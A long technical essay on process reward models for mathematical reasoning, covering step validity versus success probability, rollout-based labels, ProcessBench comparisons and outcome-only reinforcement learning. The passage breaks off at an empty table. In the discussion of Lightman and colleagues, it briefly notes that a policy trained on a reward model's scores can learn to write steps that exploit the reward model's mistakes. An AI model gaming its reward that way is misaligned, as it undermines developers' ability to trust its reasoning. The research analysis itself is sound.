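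Like the labels in *ExpRL*, this reward measures agreement with one particular solution. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't measure validity. A correct solution that uses a different method can lose most of the 0.75, so training on this reward can steer a policy away from other sound methods.

Their models improved, and the one with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 4.1 points across four benchmarks. But the gate's contribution is unknown, because the full procedure also included fine-tuning on worked solutions and on exercises in finding errors, and the researchers never trained a version without the gate.

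A gate also determines which problems a policy can learn from. StructReward's algorithm compares eight solutions to each problem and skips the problem if they all earn the same reward. With an outcome reward, the policy learns nothing when all eight answers are right, but a gated reward can still score some of those solutions higher than others. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards can differ only because of format, so the policy learns no mathematics from the hardest problems.

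Liu and colleagues instead reward the valid beginnings of failed solutions. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. They then sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. On eight of the problems, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one of 32 new attempts succeeded when the model continued from a valid beginning. A reward that preserves such beginnings can help a policy find answers it would otherwise miss.

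This reward can also change how policies rank, though, because it isn't a change in potential. It gives 1 for a right answer and α, between 0 and 1, for a wrong answer with a valid beginning. If α is 0.3, a policy that is right half the time and always begins validly earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A policy that is right 60% of the time and otherwise goes wrong immediately earns 0.60.

### An experiment that separates the two benefits

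Step labels can help both by showing where a solution went wrong and by applying a stricter standard than the answer key. Most comparisons do not separate these benefits. In the main experiment by Lightman and colleagues in 2023, a process reward model trained on human labels chose a correct answer for 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. But the two models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was ten times larger.

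A second, smaller experiment in the same paper is much more useful here, even though its models are now long out of date. Human labels were too expensive to collect again for every condition, so the researchers used their large process reward model as the judge. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- Step labels from the large model, up to the first step it rejected. It rejected a step if it gave a negative label a probability above 20%.
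- One label per solution from the large model, positive only if it accepted every step.
- One label per solution from checking the final answer.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compares small reward models trained on different sets of labels by having each model choose the best of 500 solutions to new problems. Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size. Among models trained on one label per solution, those that learned from a large reward model's verdicts did noticeably better than those that learned from final answers.

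The gap between the first and second conditions measures the value of knowing where the error is. Both use the same judge and the same standard, and they give the same information about a solution without errors. If success means that the judge accepts every step, no continuation can succeed after a rejected step, so the success probability drops to zero there. With enough rollouts scored this way, a developer could find the first error without step labels. Lightman and colleagues believe that process supervision performs well because knowing the error's location makes credit assignment easier.

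Each solution gets a single label in both the second and third conditions, so the gap between them measures the effect of changing the standard. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, like the face-mask solution. But the gap is a net effect, because the large model also makes mistakes that an answer key would catch. In one of the paper's examples, it accepted a solution to a probability problem that counted only half of the favourable outcomes and so reached a wrong answer.

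The researchers also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. The second gap therefore shows that a stricter standard in training helps a reward model find right answers. It does not measure any improvement in choosing a valid solution over an invalid one when both reach the right answer, which is the benefit that matters most to someone who cares about the reasoning itself.

These results concern only selection, where the reward models chose among solutions written by a fixed model. A policy trained on a reward model's scores can learn to write steps that exploit the reward model's mistakes, such as the miscounted probability, and neither gap measures how often that would happen.

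## How a step's validity differs from its chance of leading to success

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Suppose the numbers are 4, 5, 6 and 7. A language model combines two numbers at a time and then writes the whole calculation as a single equation. A program checks only this equation. The puzzle is useful here because a computer can work out exactly which steps are valid and which still allow a right answer.

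### Four cases

Assume for now that the model never goes back on a step.

| Step | Is it valid? | Can it lead to a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 12, leaving 4, 6 and 12 | Yes | Yes, because (12 − 6) × 4 = 24 |
| 4 × 5 = 20, leaving 6, 7 and 20 | Yes | No, because 6, 7 and 20 cannot make 24 |
| After 5 + 7 = 12: 12 − 6 = 5, leaving 4 and 5 | No | Yes, if the model still writes (5 + 7 − 6) × 4 = 24 |
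| 7 − 5 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 6 | No | No, because 4 × 6 × (7 − 5) is 48 |

The third case occurs in practice. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) reports Game of 24 solutions with wrong intermediate steps and right final answers. A false step can also be harmless because the model corrects it, as in "5 + 7 = 13. No, that's 12."

A step's chance of leading to success depends on which policy continues from it, but its validity does not. After the slip 12 − 6 = 5, one policy might ignore the 5 and write the right equation. Another might try to make 24 from 4 and 5, which is impossible.

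Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, regard rollout labels' dependence on the policy as a defect. They argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning itself, so a label that changes with the policy must contain noise. But the change is noise only if the label is supposed to measure validity. A high score for a false step that doesn't hurt the final answer is accurate as an estimate of the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* takes nearly the opposite view, that step rewards should help the model reach correct final answers, and that it may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to find one. More accurate labels wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what step labels are for.

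### Six meanings of "correct"

Researchers and labelling instructions use the word "correct" for several different properties. Suppose a model has to find the last digit of 7 × 13, which is 91, and writes:

1. 7 × 13 = 81.
2. So 7 × 13 is a multiple of 9.
3. The last digit depends only on 7 × 3, which is 21.
4. 81 ends in 1, so the answer is 1.

The answer is right. The first three steps get different verdicts depending on what "correct" means.

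| Meaning of "correct" | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in itself | No | No | Yes |
| Follows from the problem and earlier steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| All steps so far are correct | No | No | No |
| Need not be undone to reach the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful for reaching the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Actually used in reaching the answer | Yes | No | No |

Step 2 follows from step 1, because 81 is 9 × 9. But step 2 is false, because 91 is not a multiple of 9. No later step relies on it. Step 3 is true and would have been enough to answer the question, but the model takes the last digit from 81 instead.

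Step validity requires both of the first two properties, so only step 3 is valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same test for an error but labels whole beginnings of solutions rather than single steps, on the grounds that later steps inherit an earlier error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the first error, because the meaning of correctness "may become ambiguous" after it. This argument is reasonable for step 2, which a reader could judge against either 81 or 91, but less convincing for step 3, since 7 × 3 is 21 whatever came before. Labelling by the first error is simple, but it gives a negative label to every sound step after that error.

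In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort researchers' criteria for judging reasoning steps into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the question or in any documents supplied with it. A step is coherent if earlier steps provide what it needs. For example, a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from, even if a reader could work it out. People judge coherence differently. One group of researchers marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in an argument, while another marked it as unnecessary.

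Usefulness also has two meanings in the survey. A step can be useful because it belongs to a correct solution, or because it gives a model a good chance of finishing. For example, an elegant first step may belong to a correct solution that the model is too weak to complete.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. Step 4 cites 81, so the text uses step 1, but the model might have worked out the answer another way before writing anything. Lee and Hockenmaier describe "shortcut reasoning", in which a model gets the answer directly from the question and writes invalid steps around it. A labeller who sees only the text can tell whether one step refers to another, but not whether the model needed either step to reach the answer.

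### Instructions that combine the meanings

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find "major mistakes", which include both false steps and steps that the solver would have to undo. The step 4 × 5 = 20 is true but counts as a major mistake because the solver would have to undo it. The step 12 − 6 = 5 also counts because it is false, even though it does no harm. Both get the same negative label, which doesn't show why a step was marked as a mistake.

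Outcomes determine only one of these verdicts. Someone who knew the outcome test could discover that 4 × 5 = 20 is a dead end by trying every continuation, but they would miss a harmless false step, such as x = 5 in the |x| problem. So a single set of "major mistake" labels mixes verdicts that anyone could compute from outcomes with others that depend on a separate standard.

One solution that Uesato and colleagues publish contains an odd but harmless error. The problem describes a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls and a tenth as many nongendered children. The model correctly divides 30 by 10 to get 3, but calls the result "boys" and repeats on line after line that there are 3 boys. It then adds 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 nongendered children to get the right total of 123. The annotator marked the solution wrong from its first line.

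### Two process reward models for the Game of 24

Yu and colleagues separated validity from usefulness by training two process reward models on the same solutions, which a small language model had written, 100 for each of 900 puzzles. For the first reward model, a program labelled a step positive if its arithmetic was right and it used only available numbers. For the second, the program listed every correct solution to each puzzle and labelled a step positive only if it belonged to one of them. The two sets of labels agreed only 56.9% of the time. Every step in a correct solution is also valid, so almost all the disagreements must have been over valid steps that belonged to no correct solution. The researchers also trained a third model only on whether the final equations were right.

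The researchers used each model to guide the writing of new solutions. At every step, the language model wrote 20 candidates, the scoring model kept the best few, and the language model continued from those. If the scoring model kept all 20, it only chose among finished solutions at the end. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Candidates kept at each step | Trained on validity | Trained on validity and usefulness | Trained on final answers |
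|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| 10 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 72.7 | 76.7 |

When choosing among finished solutions, the model trained on validity did nearly as well as the others. A finished chain of valid steps that uses all four numbers and ends at 24 is a right answer, so checking validity is enough. An unfinished chain of valid steps may be a dead end, and training on validity doesn't teach the model to score it lower. When the model chose which one candidate to keep at each step, only 6.0% of the puzzles were solved. The language model's unguided solutions were right about 8.8% of the time, so the guidance was no better than picking at random.

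The model trained on final answers took longer to learn but eventually matched the one trained on usefulness labels. That makes sense, because in this puzzle a program can compute the usefulness labels from the outcome test by trying every continuation, so training on them didn't give the model a different goal.

The result was very different on grade-school word problems. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to sort steps into correct, incorrect and unnecessary. Their prompt defined a correct step as one that had accurate premises and helped to solve the problem, and an unnecessary step as one that was valid but unhelpful. They trained one reward model to accept unnecessary steps and another to reject them. The two sets of labels agreed 98.6% of the time, and the models performed similarly. With 20 candidates per step, 65.9% of the solutions in the final batch were right using the first model and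 67.4% using the second.

The language models in this experiment are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between 56.9% and 98.6% is more instructive because it comes largely from differences between the tasks. A valid step in the Game of 24 often leaves numbers that cannot make 24, while a valid step in a simple word problem usually helps. An experiment that uses only word problems can therefore make validity and usefulness look like the same thing.

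Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, later trained one model to give separate scores for the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success. In a preliminary test, a model trained only on correctness was better at finding errors in early steps than one trained only on success, which was better at finding them in later steps. This fits Emadi's result that outcomes give less information about a step the further it is from the end.

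The combined model chose better answers than either kind of score alone in most of the tests. However, it added the two scores, with a weight on the second. With equal weights, a valid dead end scores 1 + 0 and a harmless false step scores 0 + 1, so both total 1. Someone who wants to know why a step scored badly needs to see both scores.

### Steps that the model takes back

Models that reason at length often try an approach, abandon it and try another. Much of what they abandon is valid. For example, a model trying to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7 might write, "Try 4 × 5 = 20. That leaves 6, 7 and 20, which can't make 24." Both statements are true. Assuming something false can also be a valid step, as in a proof by contradiction, which begins with an assumption that its author expects to refute.

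Sometimes a labeller has to read ahead to know what a step means. To solve √x = x − 2, a student might square both sides, find that x is 1 or 4, and then reject 1 because √1 is not −1. The step "x is 1 or 4" is valid if it means that no other number can be a solution, but false if it means that both numbers are solutions.

"5 + 7 = 13. No, that's 12" is different, because the first sentence is false. Whether it counts as an error depends on the labelling rule. *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) generally accepts such repairs. One model first rewrites long reasoning as a short solution, leaving out failed attempts and overturned assumptions. A second model, the verifier, then looks for the first wrong step in the short solution. Under its prompt, a step counts as correct if a later revision is accurate and reasonable, and only the last revision is considered if there are several. A solution that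 tries several methods passes if its conclusion is right and at least one method is sound. The project's human annotators also accepted minor flaws that two or three sentences could fix.

Under this rule, a solution is judged by the argument the model ends up with, which is usually what a reader of the finished solution needs. The judgment also depends on a faithful summary. When experts checked 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged as wrong, they found that two were sound and had failed only because their summaries left logical gaps. To save money in that check, the researchers had used the summaries that came with the solutions instead of writing new ones.

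Xie and colleagues apply the opposite rule. They start with rollouts and use a language model to check whether each successful one explicitly corrects the step. They count those that do as failures for the step. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed, five of them by correcting the step. The proportion of successes then falls from 6/8 to 1/8. But they use hard labels, so the one remaining success would still make the label positive.

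Their adjustment no longer depends on outcomes alone, because a judge has to read the rollouts for corrections. It also misses errors that go uncorrected. If a model writes 7 × 13 = 81 and every rollout takes the correct last digit from it without noting the error, the false step keeps a perfect score.

A stricter rule counts the first false claim as an error whatever happens next. Liu and colleagues come close to this when they ask a model to find the first mistake in a solution with a wrong answer. A model that took the request literally could pick a slip that the solver fixed immediately, even if a different error much later caused the wrong answer. The same slip in a solution with a right answer would not reduce the reward, because their method gives those solutions full reward.

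These rules would encourage different behavior in a policy trained on them. Suppose a policy gets a difficult step right 60% of the time on its first attempt, and can check its work and repair 90% of its errors. If any false claim makes the step wrong, the step passes 60% of the time whether or not the policy checks. If a repaired step counts as correct, checking raises the pass rate to 96%, so only this second rule rewards the policy for finding and repairing its mistakes.

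The second rule also weakens the incentive to be careful on the first attempt. A more careful policy that is right 90% of the time at first would pass 99% of the time after checking, so its advantage over the careless policy would shrink from 30 percentage points under the strict rule to 3 if repairs count. Another drawback of the strict rule is that a policy could avoid penalties by not writing down its guesses, which would make its reasoning harder to follow.

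In examples from *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a reward model's score drops at the first error and stays low for the incorrect steps that follow. The paper presents this as an advantage over a model that can give high scores after a fatal error. If the reward model also scored repairs low, a step that fixes a mistake would score no higher than one that builds on it.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids much of this trade-off. Each of its training examples has sound steps followed by a false one, then two alternative continuations, one that corrects the false step and one that proceeds as if it were right. Training makes the correction more likely relative to the other continuation. Because both follow the same false step, training rewards the policy for how it responds to the mistake, not for making it.

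A false claim that the model later withdraws should count as a false step, but not against the final argument. A labeller can record both, and also whether the correction is valid. It's easy to be lenient about the argument in mathematics because a withdrawn claim does no damage, but an agent that deletes the wrong file can't restore it just by admitting the mistake.

### Why a perfect solver's success rate would not measure validity

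Weak policies may not fully explain the gap between a step's validity and its chance of leading to success. A weak policy may fail after a valid step or reach the right answer by chance after an invalid one, but success might not match validity exactly even with a perfect solver.

A perfect solver that can revise earlier steps recovers from every error and solves the puzzle. It corrects the mistake in 5 + 7 = 13 and abandons the dead end after 4 × 5 = 20. Every step has a success probability of 1, so labels based on that probability contain no information about validity.

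*Rewarding Progress* makes a similar point about choosing the model that completes the rollouts. A very capable model succeeds after good steps, bad steps and steps that merely restate the question, so none of them appears to change the chance of success. A very weak model fails after almost any step, so its results are just as uninformative.

A solver of middling ability can reveal more about whether a step is valid than a weak or nearly perfect one. Let s be the chance that a solver succeeds from a sound beginning, and c the chance that it notices and repairs an error. If an unrepaired error always leads to a wrong answer, the solver succeeds with probability s after a valid step and s × c after an invalid one, a difference of s × (1 − c). This difference is 0.27 for a weak solver (s = 0.3, c = 0.1), 0.45 for a better one (s = 0.9, c = 0.5), and about 0.02 for a nearly perfect one (s =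 0.99, c = 0.98). Measuring a difference as small as 0.02 reliably would take thousands of rollouts.

A step's validity still differs from its chance of leading to success when the solver can't go back. In the Game of 24, a perfect solver that had to keep its earlier moves would always succeed after 5 + 7 = 12 and always fail after 4 × 5 = 20, although both steps are valid. It would still succeed after the false step 12 − 6 = 5, by writing the right equation anyway. The two also differ when the solution's length is limited. Correcting 5 + 7 = 13 takes extra space, but so does abandoning a valid dead end, and a false step that needs no correction takes none.

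A step's chance of leading to success would match its validity only if every invalid step led to a wrong answer and every valid step left the correct answer reachable. The solver would also have to finish correctly from every valid partial solution, and always build on what was already written without correcting it.

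## What labels computed from outcomes miss

How often a rollout label is wrong about a step's validity depends on the completer's success rate, the number of rollouts and the rule for turning them into a label.

### Errors with eight rollouts

Math-Shepherd's hard labeling marks a step as correct if any of the completer's eight rollouts from that step reaches the right answer. Suppose a step is invalid but the completer recovers from it 20% of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the step is marked correct 83% of the time. If the completer recovers half the time, the step is marked correct 99.6% of the time.

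Hard problems produce the opposite error, where a valid step is labeled incorrect because every rollout from it fails. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a valid step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

| Step | Completer's success rate | Passes with 8 rollouts | Passes with 64 rollouts | Average soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, sometimes repaired | 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | 0.20 |
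| Invalid, often repaired | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.50 |
| Valid, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 96% | 0.05 |

With 64 rollouts, the valid step is almost never mislabeled, but the invalid steps almost always are. As the number of rollouts grows, the soft label, which is the share of rollouts that succeed, settles at 0.20 for the first invalid step and 0.05 for the valid one, so the invalid step scores four times as high.

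A stricter cut-off doesn't help much either. If a step needed four successes out of eight, the first invalid step would pass only 6% of the time, but the second would still pass 64% of the time and the valid step would almost never pass. Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs from one eighth to seven eighths, and their reward models got worse as the cut-off rose.

The errors also add up over a solution. If a solution contains three valid steps that each have a 5% success rate, at least one of them fails 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues discard every step after the first failure, so one wrong label can remove the rest of a sound solution from the training data.

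### Four sets of labels and two tests

To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on four sets of labels. The first was Math-Shepherd's public rollout labels. They made the second by following the same method with newer models and 860,000 solutions. For the third, a 72-billion-parameter model judged the steps of the same solutions. The fourth was PRM800K's human labels.

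The first test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. People marked the first error in each solution or recorded that there was none. A reward model has to identify the first wrong step in a flawed solution and accept every step of a sound one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two kinds of solution. This mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

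The second test was best-of-8 selection on seven mathematics benchmarks, which counts only right final answers.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Newer rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

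Math-Shepherd's labels came last on both tests. The other three finished in opposite orders on the two tests, with human labels the best of the three for finding errors and the worst for choosing answers. But their best-of-8 scores differed by only one percentage point, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%, which beat all four reward models.

The sets also differ in size, in their problems and in the models that wrote the solutions. Only the newer rollout labels and the model judge's labels cover the same solutions. Compared with those rollout labels, the judge's labels led to a score 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench and 0.6 points lower in best-of-8. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between looking ahead and reading the step, because the judge was a large model with its own mathematical knowledge.

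The results depended strongly on problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. On grade-school problems, the newer rollout labels gave the best F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, they gave 19.8 against 44.3. The rollout-trained model accepted only 54% of the sound solutions there, while the judge-trained model accepted 95%. This would be expected if rollouts often fail after valid steps on hard problems.

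On easy problems, success is a good proxy for validity. Uesato and colleagues had found something similar on grade-school problems, where a reward model trained on labels for final answers agreed more with step labels than with its own training labels.

### When the answer is right and a step is wrong

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report that the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. These averages weight the four problem sets equally, although the grade-school set contributes only seven solutions. Weighting every solution equally gives about 4% and 33%.

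The rollout-trained model is poor at finding errors in general, so the gap alone doesn't show that right answers are a special problem for it. A better comparison is with each model's accuracy on all flawed solutions:

| Problem set | Rollout labels: all flawed solutions | Rollout labels: right answer, wrong step | Human labels: all flawed solutions | Human labels: right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
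| MATH | 18.9% | 9.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 28.2% |

The model trained on human labels did about as well when the answer was right as it did overall, while the rollout-trained model's accuracy fell by roughly half or more when the answer was right. Random labelling errors would hurt performance on both right and wrong answers, so the extra loss on right answers suggests that the two kinds of labels measure different things.

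Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A reward model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. For their final 7-billion-parameter model, they applied the same filter to 3 million examples and kept half. The model reached an F1 of 73.5 and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers.

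That last figure is surprising because the filter removes most of the relevant examples. When a wrong step does no harm, the rollouts indicate no error but the judge flags one, so the solution is dropped. The model must have learned to recognise errors mostly from solutions where they caused failure, then applied this to solutions where they didn't. Removing the misleading labels was apparently enough, but identifying them required a judge that read the steps.

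### Repairing the labels

More rollouts or better statistics should fix rollout labels if noise is their only problem. But if the labels measure the wrong thing, only a judge that applies a different standard can fix them. Several groups have tried to improve the labels, with and without such a judge.

More rollouts don't appear to be enough to make rollout labels match human labels. Xie and colleagues found large deviations between the two however many rollouts they sampled. On steps from PRM800K, hard labels agreed with human labels only 61% to 67% of the time across seven models. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, barely more than the 61% for one with 7 billion. Some of the disagreement must come from PRM800K's rules about clarity, which even a perfect check of validity wouldn't reproduce.

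In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the labels without an outside judge. They compared labels from four models' rollouts with ProcessBench's human labels. The rollout labels tended to put the first error too early when the model rarely solved the problem, and too late when a strong model usually solved it. The late placements occurred because the strong model repaired early mistakes until too many had accumulated.

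Their method, SCAN, therefore measures how often the completer solves each problem from scratch and keeps the problems it usually solves. For the steps just before the first failure, SCAN divides the success rate after the step by the success rate from scratch, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch but only 30% of the time after a given step, that step gets a label of 0.5.

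With a 7-billion-parameter completer, this cut the share of noisy labels from 51.8% to 29.4%. A reward model trained on 197,000 SCAN examples then scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, while the same base model trained on human labels scored 56.5. The paper's headline gain of 39 points is a misleading measure of the effect of cleaning the labels, because the baseline is the base model prompted as a critic, not a model trained on uncleaned rollouts.

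Nobody read a step to produce these labels, so much of the average gap on ProcessBench must have been noise. But the advantage over human labels came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model scored 45.9, against 50.7 for the model trained on human labels, and accepted only 48% of the sound solutions, against 87%. SCAN also treats every step as correct if the solution's final answer is right. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such solutions stay undetected, and call purely rollout-based labels insufficient for this reason.

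The size of the gain depends on the completer and the problems. When *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applied SCAN to Math-Shepherd's data with an older completer, F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that the completer's ability must match the problem's difficulty.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a related fix in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They pass a step only if the estimated success rate after it is more than half the rate from scratch. This would correct two of the errors in the earlier calculation. An invalid step that cuts the completer's success rate from 80% to 20% would fail, because the ratio is 0.25. A valid step on a hard problem that lowers the rate from 6% to 5% would pass, because the ratio is 0.83.

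The rule needs enough rollouts to estimate such low rates, so the researchers keep sampling from the start of each problem until more than ten attempts succeed. The rule still passes an invalid step that leaves a 50% success rate on the 80% problem. It also passes a harmless error, because the ratio is 1.

No judge labels the steps in this method, but Sun and colleagues used human labels once, looking at 1,000 labelled steps to choose the cut-off of one half. With only 50,000 training steps, their reward model chose correct answers more often than models trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. It also beat PRM800K for two of the three models that wrote the solutions. They tested only final answers, so their results can't show whether the reward model got better at recognising valid steps.

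Xie and colleagues used a judge to discount rollouts that succeed by correcting the step, which raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then raised F1 to 57.4 by training the reward model in several rounds, each time replacing a label with the model's own score if the two differed by more than a set amount. The later rounds needed no further judging, but they started from labels that the judge had already corrected.

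In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the judge's corrections and to 35.8 after the repeated training. The false step led to a wrong answer in this solution, so an accurate estimate of the chance of success could also have been low. The high score reflects rollouts in which a capable completer goes back and factors 481.

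The repairs suggest that noise and a different target both contribute to the missed errors. Cleaning the statistics recovers many errors that cause wrong answers, but it cannot recover harmless errors, because they don't change the success rate.

### What models can learn from final answers alone

Rollout labels are only one way to extract information about steps from outcomes, and research from 2026 suggests that they are not the best one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a reward model on final answers without running any rollouts. After each step, the model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. The method combines these estimates into one score for the whole solution:

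error score = Σₜ wₜ × pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ / α).

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for steps where an error seems more likely. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and α = 1, the score is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a simple average. Training pushes the score towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right.

Simply taking the highest estimate didn't work. The model learned to make useful predictions only after the last step, where the answer is visible, and so became an ordinary outcome reward model.

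Using Math-Shepherd's solutions, the weighted method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for rollout labels with the same base model. The researchers chose α using one of ProcessBench's four problem sets, so the method used a little human information about steps.

They also trained a different base model on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, each with a single label recording whether people had found any error in it. The model scored 64.3, close to its score with labels on every step. As in Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment, one label per solution can teach a model what counts as an error, and the model can then locate most errors itself, but the label still has to come from someone who read the steps.

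Other results are harder to compare because the base models and training data differ. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer, and scored 34.6 against 27.7 for rollout labels. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model so that its score at every point in a solution would predict its score at the end. It scored 44.9, the highest of the outcome-only models in that comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3 with step labels. Nikulkov notes that the intermediate scores capture the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

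Fan and colleagues' model scored 85.2, higher than any of these, but it had instructions to judge validity.

### Choosing answers

A developer who only wants right answers may have no reason to penalise a harmless error. If the only right answer among eight candidates comes from a solution that contains an error, a strict judge of steps will tend to reject that solution and choose one with a wrong answer. Labels computed from outcomes can then work better, because they measure what the developer wants.

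Better error detection adds little in best-of-N selection. In Ding and colleagues' best-of-8 test, the SCAN model and Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model both chose right answers 70.1% of the time, although the SCAN model scored 14 points lower on ProcessBench, which measures error detection. Zhang and colleagues also compared their process reward model with an outcome reward model at 72 billion parameters. The process model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and the outcome model scored 38.9, but their best-of-8 accuracies were 69.3% and 68.9%. With 64 candidates on a slightly different group of benchmarks, the outcome model was more accurate, at 60.5% against 59.2%.

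The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores measure. Multiplying them or taking the lowest makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is valid. But if each score is the probability of reaching the right answer from that step, the last score already takes the whole solution into account. Suppose scores of this second kind are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for a solution that starts on a difficult route, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for another. The second solution has the higher product (0.39 versus 0.27) and the higher minimum (0.6 versus 0.5), but the first is more likely to have the right answer because its last score is 1.0 rather than 0.6.

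Using the last step's score instead of multiplying all the scores raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd model from 64.3% to 65.4%. The model trained on human labels did best with the lowest score, at 65.6%. The two models were almost equally accurate when each used a suitable rule, so part of the earlier ranking came from multiplying scores that shouldn't be multiplied. But three other public models trained on rollout labels did 0.1 to 1.8 points worse with the last score than with multiplication.

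Zhang and colleagues also found that four public reward models, including Math-Shepherd's original one, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They see this as a sign that process reward models are turning into outcome reward models. This behaviour is reasonable for a model that estimates success, because a completer can still recover from a mistake partway through a solution, but not after it has written the wrong answer.

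*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting error detection alongside accuracy at choosing answers, since the two measure different properties.

Reading the solution can still help with choosing answers. Xie and colleagues' repairs raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to judge candidate solutions and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But a judge that writes out its reasoning is much slower. On the same hardware, Ding and colleagues' reward model scored 44 solutions a second, while a reasoning model of similar size took two seconds to judge one.

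## Whether rewarding only answers produces valid reasoning

Labels computed from outcomes can't reveal an error that doesn't affect the answer, but that matters less if training on answers makes such errors rare. Sound reasoning is usually the most reliable way to reach a correct answer, so a policy rewarded only for its answers might learn to reason soundly without anyone checking its steps.

### The argument that answers are enough

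Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this intuition into a theorem. It concerns GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares them. Each solution earns the outcome reward R. Its advantage, which here belongs to the whole solution rather than to a step, is

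(R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation.

Let p be the proportion of the policy's solutions whose reasoning is correct, which Wen and colleagues define as logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it isn't. The theorem's main assumption is that α > β. It also requires a group that includes both right and wrong answers and is large enough to give stable averages.

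The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, so the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: (β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training reinforces correct reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises throughout training.

The argument depends on the values of α and β in practice. Figures in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), allow a rough estimate. They sampled solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before doing any training of their own, and used a language model to judge every step.

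| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
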